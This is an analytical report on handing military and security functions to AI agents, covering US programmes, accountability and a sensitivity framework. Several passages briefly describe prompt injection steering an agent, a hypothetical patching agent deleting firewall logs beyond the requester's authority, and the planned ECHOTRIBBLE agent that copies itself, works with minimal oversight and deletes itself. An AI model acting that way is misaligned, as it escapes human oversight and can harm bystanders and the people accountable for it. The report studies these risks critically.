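# Delegating Sensitive Military and Security Functions to AI Agents

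## AI agents and the security work they can be given

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. It is built around a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and has tools, a memory of earlier steps, and permissions that determine which other systems it can access. Businesses use agents to write software and answer customers. According to *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, governments and militaries are already trying them in planning, logistics, intelligence analysis and support for commanders' decisions.

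Official advice differs on how far to go. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from five countries, including the US National Security Agency, issued joint guidance telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). A month later the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered American security agencies to speed up adoption and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". The memorandum also calls for testing and human accountability, so one can reconcile the two documents, but only by deciding which tasks are sensitive. The six agencies offer little help with that decision beyond advice to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

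### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software wrapped around the model turns it into an agent, by running a loop.

The loop starts when a person, or a preset trigger such as an incoming email, supplies a goal. The software gives the model the goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools, which might include a search engine, a database or a system for pointing satellites. The model writes a plan that breaks the goal into sub-goals, then writes a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model compares the result with the plan, saves anything it may need later to its memory, and writes the next request. This continues until the model's output marks the goal as met, the time or money runs out, or the agent reaches a point where its designers require a person's approval. Some agents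 also create sub-agents and assign them parts of the job.

*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, divides the same machinery into four modules: perception, cognition, action and learning. The term "learning" can mislead, because in most agents of this kind the model stays fixed during the work and only the notes and results available to it change.

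Instructions and evidence both reach the model as text, through the same channel, so an outsider who can plant text where the agent will read it has a way to steer it. This is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different days. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than it would be for conventional software.

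The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. If each step has a 99% chance of going right and any single mistake spoils the result, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99^50) and a 200-step task about 13%. Real agents can do better than this by catching and fixing their own mistakes, or worse when a false result enters their memory and every later step builds on it.

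### Chatbots, scripts and autonomous weapons

A chatbot only answers prompts, so a bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent built on the same model can itself send emails, delete files or turn a camera.

Older automation can act, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote. A script might send an alert when a sensor detects a vehicle leaving a gate. Rickli and Knappe point out that planning programs such as STRIPS and NOAH worked out sequences of actions long before language models existed, and that highly autonomous software has scheduled airlines and traded shares for years. An engineer can read the rules of such a system and look for cases they miss. Nobody can list those cases for a language-model agent, because it improvises. Improvising makes the agent useful outside narrow domains but also hard to certify.

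Autonomous weapons are a different category from AI agents. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, chooses and attacks targets without further human input, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Such a weapon need not contain a language model. The Israeli Harpy drone, which hunts radar emitters, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security. An AI agent with no weapon can still influence who gets attacked through its work on maps, messages and spreadsheets.

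Companies do not keep to these distinctions. CSIS compared leading firms' definitions of agents against seven features, including memory, planning, learning and reliance on a language model. The firms agreed only that agents are autonomous, and they disagreed about what autonomy means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but McKinsey has suggested that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent. Some of this inconsistency comes from marketing. Rickli and Knappe describe "agent washing", the relabelling of simple chatbots as agents, and cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents had a real one.

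The confusion can waste a defence ministry's money and lead it to test the wrong thing. A tender for "agentic capabilities" lets one bidder offer a chatbot and another offer a system that starts operations on its own, and both comply. A test of factual questions suits a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what a system will do with forty tool calls and write access to a logistics database. CSIS recommends that agencies drop the label and ask where a system sits in the workflow, what it can start without approval, whom it works with, who is accountable for its actions, and which human routines it disrupts. That seems right, though a buyer can answer the last question only after watching staff use the system. The questions about approval and accountability are the ones to settle before signing, and they require a clear idea of what a person hands over when delegating.

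### Task, authority and responsibility

Delegation means giving an agent the power to make choices within a task while a person or institution remains answerable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it differently, as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Delegation does involve more than dividing up a job, but authority, responsibility and accountability do not all transfer together.

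When a captain tells a lieutenant to find a route across a valley, the captain delegates the task and some authority, since the lieutenant may choose the river road over the ridge. The lieutenant now answers for the choice of road, while the captain still answers for the order and for choosing that lieutenant. An AI agent in the lieutenant's place would receive the same task and authority, but it would not answer for the choice, because no one can court-martial it. If the captain doesn't answer for the choice of road as well, nobody does, and legal writers call this outcome a responsibility gap.

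American policy tends to keep responsibility with people. Under the White House memorandum, commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable", though that sentence concerns civil liberties and privacy obligations, not every harm an agent might do. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which, as worded, excludes AI agents.

People can also give an agent authority without intending to. An order to "list the main threats in the district" lets the agent decide what counts as a threat and where to end the list. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may set its own sub-goals. Much military language is habitually open-ended because officers expect subordinates to fill in the details from shared training.

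An agent's technical permissions can also exceed the authority of the person instructing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The agent had permission to delete them, but the insider had no authority to order the deletion, and nothing in the system compared the two. The agencies most strongly recommend least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires.

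In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) of the National Defense University use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for an agent's unprogrammed behaviour that exceeds its commander's intent. The term probably doesn't fit the usual case, because insubordination means refusing an order one has understood. The patching agent did as it was told, and an agent that goes too far will often be acting within the letter of a loose order. Annett and Giordano are more persuasive on records. A log that traces a recommendation back to its data shows which inputs influenced it, and a commander who has to justify an attack needs reasons why it should have happened at all.

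### The kill chain and the loop

Military writers describe an attack as a kill chain, the sequence of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving an attack, striking it and assessing the result. American forces commonly divide the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means determining the target's location, and "target" covers choosing a weapon and getting approval.

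Different people make the decisions along the chain at different times. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate from dynamic targeting, in an edition that predates the update announced in the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). Deliberate targeting works three to four days ahead. Staff develop the targets, the joint force commander approves the missions, and the air component commander then passes authority to engage to the crews who fly them. Dynamic targeting handles targets that emerge during the day's operations. The steps are largely the same, but some targets are fleeting, so staff must act almost at once.

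People usually describe the human role as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no role once the system is running. The Congressional Research Service matches these to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

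How autonomous a weapon is depends on what its operators allow it to do as much as on how it is built. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can by some accounts run a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so Just Security classes the drone as a potentially autonomous weapon run as a semi-autonomous one. The categories also blur in use. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, and the tanks scatter for cover in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive. If the drones then search out the tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

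Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, suggest dropping terms such as "human in the loop" for autonomous weapons because they falsely imply that someone is watching throughout. The objection is reasonable, since the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" does not require a person to control the weapon manually. The terms are still useful when applied to a single act rather than a whole system. An agent might find, fix and track a target with nobody in the loop, then wait for a person's approval before anything fires. Calling the whole arrangement "human in the loop" would describe only the last of these acts.

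Agents fit most easily into those earlier acts, which the weapons policy covers least. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would treat an agent that proposes courses of action. In June 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which suggests that at least the committee's members see a gap. The White House had separately ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

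### What makes a function sensitive

A sensitive function is security work in which an error or misuse can kill people, take away their liberty, expose secrets, start or widen a conflict, or shift political power. The term covers much more than weapons. Six questions help distinguish these tasks from one another.

- Can anyone undo the act? Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it. Most of the gap between a recommendation and an order is of this kind.
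- Does it involve force or coercion? A strike plainly does, and so does an entry on a list that gets a traveller detained at the border.
- How much time is there? A plan due in three days leaves room for a second opinion. A launcher that will be gone in ten minutes does not, and agents can in any case work faster than people can monitor them.
- Can a person check the output independently? An engineer can run a piece of code. A judgement about a foreign general's intentions is much harder to test, and a check means little if the checker sees only the evidence that the agent picked out.
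- Can an adversary feed the inputs? Intelligence work fails this one almost by definition, since the other side writes the messages, paints the decoys and knows when the satellites pass.
- Does the law reserve the decision to an official? A judge signs a warrant. Under Pentagon policy, three named senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins. An agent could assemble the file for either, but it cannot supply the signature.

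The answers cannot simply be added into a score. One bad answer, such as that a use of force is irreversible, can be enough to make a task too dangerous to delegate. Other answers are tolerable alone but dangerous together. Time pressure, for example, matters far more when nobody can check the output. Routine tasks can also be risky. Ordering spare parts involves no violence, and staff can cancel an order, but a foreign intelligence service may be able to infer from the pattern of orders which squadron is about to move.

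The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They also want controls that stop an agent cleared for low-risk work from drifting into riskier work. Such controls are hard to implement when the risk depends on what someone else does with the agent's output.

### An agent watches a port

In an invented case, an officer on a night shift tells an agent to watch a foreign port and report if missile launchers move. The agent can request satellite images, steer one drone offshore, read intercepted radio traffic and search old reports. It has no weapon. Before the officer sees anything, the agent has to decide at least the following.

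1. Where the port ends. The rail yard two kilometres inland may or may not count.
2. What a launcher is. One truck has a long shape under a tarpaulin, another is a bare chassis that could carry a missile.
3. What counts as moving. Forty metres into a shed could be maintenance, or the first stage of leaving.
4. Which sensor to task. It sends the drone along the north road from 02:15 to 03:05, so nothing watches the south gate. If the drone flies low enough to see under netting, the crews may hear it and react.
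5. How often to look, and whether a cloudy image is worth a second request.
6. Whether to give the radio traffic to a sub-agent, and how to describe what matters in it.
7. What is normal. Its memory holds three weeks of observations, including an exercise in which launchers drove out and came back.
8. Which conflicting report to trust. A satellite image at 02:10 shows six launchers. A radio message at 02:50 implies that two are leaving. A radar image at 03:20 shows six shapes again. Perhaps two of the shapes are decoys, or perhaps the message was a plant.
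9. How sure to be before raising the alarm. The order set no threshold.
10. Whether to report now or wait for the next satellite pass at 04:40.
11. What to leave out: the radar image, the unwatched gate, the earlier exercise.
12. How to word the result, whether to attach options, and which option to put first.

At 03:30 the officer reads the agent's report that two launchers left the port at about 02:50, with a suggestion to alert the strike cell. This is nominally decision support, the use of AI to sort information or propose options that a person then accepts or rejects. The officer is in the loop for everything that follows. But the agent chose to write "two launchers have left" rather than "two launchers may have left; radar still shows six", and the two wordings could lead the officer to give different orders.

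The task has mixed results on the six tests. A report is easy to correct, though the fifty minutes of missing coverage at the south gate cannot be recovered. The agent uses no force, and no law requires that an official write the report. Time is short, the adversary can shape every input, and the officer cannot check the conclusion without seeing the radar image that the agent left out. If the strike cell acts on the report, the agent's surveillance becomes part of a kill chain even though nobody changed its instructions.

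A human analyst on the same shift would also make all twelve choices, and would sometimes make them less well. But the officer could ask the analyst about the south gate, would know from experience whether this analyst tends to raise false alarms, and could hold the analyst to account in the morning. Forty copies of one agent may also share a blind spot, whereas forty analysts at different ports would each have their own habits. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little variety among delegates makes them fail at the same time.

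The officer could make several of these choices in advance instead of leaving them to the agent, by defining the port and what counts as movement, requiring the agent to attach every conflicting report and list the gaps in coverage, and keeping control of the drone. A buyer could write the same requirements into the contract and test whether the agent meets them, for example by giving it a planted radio message and checking whether the officer receives the radar image that contradicts it. These measures lengthen reports and add requests for approval, and an officer who receives dozens of them in a night may stop reading them closely.

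## Which functions governments are handing over

The agent at the port is fictional, but the US armed forces are buying software for much of the same work. The public evidence consists of strategies, calls for bids, contracts, press releases and a few leaked files, which support different conclusions. A strategy is evidence of what a minister wants. A call for bids usually means that an office doesn't have what it is asking for. A contract shows that the government has spent money or soon will. Press officers have reasons to make a product sound finished, and secrecy may keep the most sensitive uses out of the public record. For each function, then, it matters whether an agency plans to use AI, is testing it, or already depends on it. Officials also often write "AI" without saying whether they mean an agent, a chatbot or an image classifier, so some of the programmes they describe may not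 involve agents.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, sets up seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology firms try out ways of fighting with and against AI.
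- Agent Network, which develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Ender's Foundry, for faster simulations of combat.
- Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant, which would move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
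- GenAI.mil, a portal giving three million staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents, a standard way to build and deploy agents for office work.

The description of Project Grant is vague enough to cover anything from better charts to software that recommends how to threaten an adversary. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which supports the projects, uses the same wording on its website. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office but kept its programmes, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

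Hegseth put speed above most other things, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend. Each project had six months to give users a first demonstration, and new models must reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and Hegseth's list of possible blockers includes testing and certification. Future funding will depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Usage is much easier to count than mission impact, so an agent that staff consult constantly but rarely check could do well under this system.

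Public records suggest a large change since 2025. In June 2025, Friar and Payne searched for military uses of agents on behalf of a Pentagon information centre. They found no mention of "agentic warfare" on any .mil website, and the most notable project they found was a planning tool called Thunderforge (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Their research was limited to four hours, so they may have missed some projects. By February 2026 the Pentagon was reporting 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for Congress. The auditors' sample included agents and automatic target recognition. A "use" can be anything from one small tool to a system with thousands of users, so the total is a poor measure of how much work has been handed over.

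### Office work, secrets and clearances

The Pentagon has gone furthest with office work. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. A senior official said in September that 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, and that there were roughly 80,000 generative AI users at the start of the administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The department also plans to put the latest models on its secret and top-secret networks.

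Counts of agents are harder to interpret. An official said earlier in 2026 that staff had built 100,000. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google paid for, reports more than half a million, including 40,000 in the first week. Both numbers may be right, since they come from different times, but neither measures how many agents are still used or how many can change anything in another system. Some may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions, and a company that sells the tool has an incentive to include them in its count.

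Most of the work governments are handing over is drafting and summarising, where a mistake does little harm. One exception is the seemingly clerical task of writing reports to Congress, described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Congress relies on such reports to oversee the Pentagon, so a wrong number that nobody catches misinforms lawmakers.

The use of AI to classify documents is at an earlier stage. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial to start within six months, using an Air Force system called ACME. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), hundreds of officials have authority to make original classification decisions, the first judgements that information needs protection and how much. The Air Force blames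 their manual process for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the defence department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

It is unclear how much of the classification decision the software would make. Feinberg's memo envisages ACME as "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions. That could mean a searchable library of officials' decisions, which would be useful and fairly safe, or software that makes the decisions itself. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but also spread errors faster. He also raised the problem of aggregation, in which an adversary pieces together a secret from several individually harmless documents. An agent that judges documents one at a time would miss this, as many human reviewers do.

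In personnel vetting, an official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency said it was trying to have AI "make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). These decisions could include whether two records refer to the same person, or whether an old debt matters. Like the port agent's choices, they determine what the human sees. Mistakes can end an innocent person's career or give a spy a clearance. "Months to hours" measures only speed, so readers would also need to know how often the AI and an experienced investigator disagree, and who turns out to be right.

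### Logistics

The chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages $52 billion in goods and services, said at an event with Google and Accenture that the agency has about 55 AI business uses in production and 200 more waiting (GovExec 2026, sponsored content). He called agents "probably our holy grail", which suggests the agency doesn't have them yet.

Other logistics work is closer to operations. During the Iran war, technical experts embedded with US Transportation Command built dozens of prototype applications alongside its staff (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The Pentagon has also bought tools from Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs (Defense Daily, *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*). The Army has a project for AI-driven supply chains and for agents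 that help prepare its budget (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*).

Logistics suits AI agents because staff can check their forecasts against actual demand. If an agent underestimates how many filters a depot needs, the staff find out when they run out. This feedback is slower in war, when a missed delivery may lead to deaths before anyone can correct the forecast.

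### Intelligence sorting and campaign planning

Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said on a conference panel that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and taken a huge burden off human analysts. But he said of the next step, "automated analysis on the intel community side, that doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). His doubts are more credible than most of his department's praise for AI because they go against the prevailing view there. Still, he is one official in one service, and programmes he could not discuss may have got further.

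Recognition is also easier to check than interpretation. A second analyst can tell from a photograph whether an object is a launcher, but not whether it left for an exercise or an attack.

Campaign planning involves many judgements of the latter sort. Thunderforge, the project that Friar and Payne singled out, began in March 2025 with a prototype contract for Scale AI from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Anduril and Microsoft supply other parts of the system, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The system is for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and its planned tasks include campaign development, strategic assessment and allocating resources across a whole theatre (Defense One, 2025). According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, agents will simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action.

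It seems sensible to have several agents, each covering a domain such as air or logistics, criticise a plan that people have written and flag weaknesses they missed. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from IEEE Spectrum, describes a June 2025 tabletop exercise that tested some of these functions while the project was still in its early stages. A bad criticism wastes a planner's time, but when agents also write the options, a bad idea that no person thought of can pass through the whole process.

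The evidence that Thunderforge works is poor. An advertisement, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%. *Media Monitor* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups, in tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Mission analysis is only one of seven steps in American joint planning. If it took a quarter of the total time, a 36% saving there would shorten the whole process by 9%. Neither page gives the number of teams, what they had to plan, or who judged the quality, so a buyer could not rely on the result, though it may be real.

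### Target nomination

Agent Network, the second of Hegseth's projects, is closer to the use of force. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced its launch with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The system uses software from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

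That assurance still allows a great deal of delegation. Suppose sensors pick up 400 possible targets overnight and an agent shows the commander three of them, with a recommended weapon for each. The commander selects one. In the Pentagon's sense, a human has selected the target, but the agent has removed 397 candidates that nobody will look at, and it may have ranked the other three. Whether this is acceptable depends on details the announcement omits, such as whether a commander can see the discarded candidates and how often the agents are wrong. Its reference to testing is in the future tense: Agent Network "will be subject to rigorous testing" throughout development and fielding.

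Agent Network's press release is also hard to reconcile with Damchik's remark, five months later, that automated analysis does not exist. Turning raw intelligence into options for a commander would seem to require some analysis. Agent Network may do a shallower job than the press release implies, or Damchik may have meant something more demanding by "analysis". I expect the press release to be less reliable than Damchik's remark.

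Maven, software that dates from 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to GAO. American forces used it in the Iran war. Militaries are still testing newer tools that propose how to respond to a detection. In one experiment, six company teams and an Air Force squadron worked with allied operators on software that generated courses of action for tasks such as long-range strikes, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*.

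### Cyber defence

Army Cyber Command already uses AI to search the data its networks produce. According to the U.S. Army, the command's NimbusAI and GuardianGPT tools let a soldier ask questions in ordinary language and get a briefing back. A task force of about ten people builds the command's agents and trains each one in a particular work role, according to the commander's account in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the first agent took about 45 days and that the agents' jobs range from writing situation reports to "red teaming", or attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses. Humans keep the decisions that involve risk, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*.

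Performance figures are scarce here too. An earlier Army prototype, Panoptic Junction, had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity, according to FedTech (2025). How useful that is depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the system catches 87 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless events, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A person can't investigate them all, and an agent that responds to each one automatically will mostly disrupt legitimate work.

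The Army wants automatic responses because it expects cyberattacks on a scale that people cannot handle. In April 2026 it invited technology companies to work through a fictional Indo-Pacific crisis with continuous cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). One result was Project Griffin, which would let detection agents "autonomously respond in conjunction with a human operator", according to an official quoted by AFCEA. The phrase could mean that the operator approves each response or only watches. Agents that can isolate machines and block traffic are also attractive targets. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, an Army official said that if adversaries attack the agents, "now we're exposed".

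US Cyber Command is building infrastructure to switch between models from any vendor, possibly including Chinese open-source ones, its chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This protects the command against losing a supplier, but it would need to test its agents again after each switch, because a test covers only one model with one set of tools.

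### ECHOTRIBBLE and cyber attack

Army Cyber Command also wants agents that attack. Its ECHOTRIBBLE programme is unusually well documented because public contracting records and leaked documents support each other.

The public records describe a tool that would move through computer networks on its own and neutralise "identified threats/targets". It "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In an example from the slides for a vendor event on 24 June, the software starts from a single laptop, looks for neighbouring devices and produces a separate version of itself for each type it finds (an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC). Companies submitted 65 proposals, five of which were presented to assessors in October, and the command picked one on 8 October without naming the company, according to *US Army picks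 a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites a leaked question-and-answer paper for vendors, which says that the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it, temporarily or completely, or deleting something from it. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), adds that the agents would report back as little as possible and effectively self-destruct when finished. The Army could set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but the leaked documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior". Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.

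All this describes something the Army wants to buy. In the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, but in October the winning company was still waiting for a contract. If the work does take six months, a prototype is more likely in the spring of 2027 or later.

The agent works without oversight because any message home could reveal it to the defenders, and on an air-gapped system it may have no way to send one. A supervisor can't stop an agent that is out of contact, so people have to exercise their judgement before release, by specifying the target, the triggers, limits on copying and a date on which the software deletes itself. But the agent still improvises as it carries out these instructions. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told Biddle that the agent might hit its target but also take down an American water utility on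 the way, because the adversary was using the utility's computers. A human operator who saw the utility's name on a screen could stop, but the agent would have to recognise what the computers are for, with limited time and perhaps misleading labels.

A worm with fixed rules can also spread too far, as Stuxnet did after its attack on Iranian centrifuges. Engineers could at least work out from Stuxnet's code what it would do on a given machine. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so its review process would not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE.

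### Missile defence and nuclear warning

Militaries automated air and missile defence long before language models existed. The American Patriot and Aegis systems have modes in which software can engage incoming missiles under human supervision, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. The task is narrow. Radar measures speed and trajectory, and engineers can test the rules against many simulated attacks. A language model would add little to the final interception and would be slower. Agents could more plausibly help allocate interceptors between cities and bases, a planning decision made under extreme time pressure.

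The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, mainly for drones and robots. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs authorisation from Congress, and its mission statement concerns cheap uncrewed systems, so it is weak evidence about delegation to AI agents.

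The public documents on nuclear warning consist mostly of promises. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision itself. The 2022 commitment is broader, since "informing" plausibly covers the warning that reaches the president. Hegseth's strategy does not mention nuclear weapons, though it refers to special initiatives in classified annexes.

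### Other governments

The evidence from other countries is thinner, and much of it concerns narrower software than language-model agents. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. NATO went further in 2025 and bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters. It listed language models among the system's features, but the purchase does not show which decisions officers let the system influence.

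The most detailed accounts of Israel's military use of AI come from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine* in 2024 about software that listed suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes their description. Ukraine's government is keen to publicise its battlefield software and drones that can home in on a target after losing their radio link. Its claims need the same caution as a vendor's because it is trying to win a war and finance weapons.

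China is the hardest country to assess. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Their paper shows interest and some technical ability, but it does not show that any unit uses the tool. Because China's military is secretive, research papers may overstate or understate what it has in service.

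The Brazilian paper *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about limits than most of the American documents. It would give agents the most freedom in administrative work and only let them issue alerts and suggestions in combat, with no autonomous offensive action. It would also measure how often people override the agent and how long approval takes. Both are worth measuring, because an override rate near zero could mean either an excellent agent or an inattentive supervisor. The authors work at a Brazilian military engineering school, and their system is a design on paper, not government policy.

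### Where the attraction and the danger coincide

The table rates a typical task in each function on the six tests of sensitivity. "High" means the test gives more reason for caution. The ratings are judgements, and those for a particular task can differ a lot from the ones in its row.

| Function | US status, late 2026 | Hard to undo | Force or coercion | Time pressure | Hard to check | Adversary feeds inputs | Reserved to an official |
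|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | In wide use | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Classification | Pilot ordered | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Personnel vetting | In partial use | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Logistics | In use; more in development | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Intelligence sorting | Recognition in use; analysis disputed | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Low |
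| Campaign planning | Prototype; vendor reports deployment | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Target nomination | Agent Network launched | Medium | High | High | High | High | High |
| Cyber defence | Tools in use; automatic response in development | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Cyber attack | Bid chosen | High | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Air and missile defence | Older automation in service | High | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
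| Nuclear warning | No agent project in the January strategy | High | High | High | High | High | High |

The functions are listed only roughly in order of rising sensitivity. Classification comes second because it involves no force, but nobody can take back a secret once an adversary has read it. Target nomination is rated "medium" for difficulty of reversal because a commander can still reject it, but the rating would be "high" after a strike.

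A function is attractive to automate when it involves a large volume of work, needs speed, is short of staff, or produces output that someone can easily check. Only the last of these also makes delegation safer. When people can't keep up with the work for any of the other three reasons, they usually can't keep up with checking it either.

The classification backlog shows why checking a sample of the software's work may not be enough. At a minute a page, one person working full time would need about 1,300 years to review 140 million pages. Software could finish far sooner, and people could check a random 1% of the pages in about 13 person-years. But if the software mislabeled one page in a thousand, there would be 140,000 errors, and the sample would catch only about 1,400. Checking would reveal the error rate but leave nearly all the errors uncorrected, which is acceptable for old canteen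 contracts but not for documents that might identify an informant.

The pressure to automate target nomination and cyber defence is strong because sensors produce more detections than analysts can examine, and attackers may move faster than an operator can read an alert. In cyber defence, an agency can reduce the danger by limiting agents to responses that it can reverse, such as disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes. Target nomination has no equivalent safeguard once a commander acts on the list, which leaves little room to correct a mistake.

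## Legal and ethical arguments over what may be delegated

Supporters of delegating work as sensitive as target nomination to agents have a serious case. Headquarters receive more images, intercepts and reports than their staffs can review. Some decisions must be made within seconds, often by people who are tired or frightened, and rival armed forces are developing the same tools. Each of these claims supports delegating some tasks, but not always the same ones.

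### The case for speed

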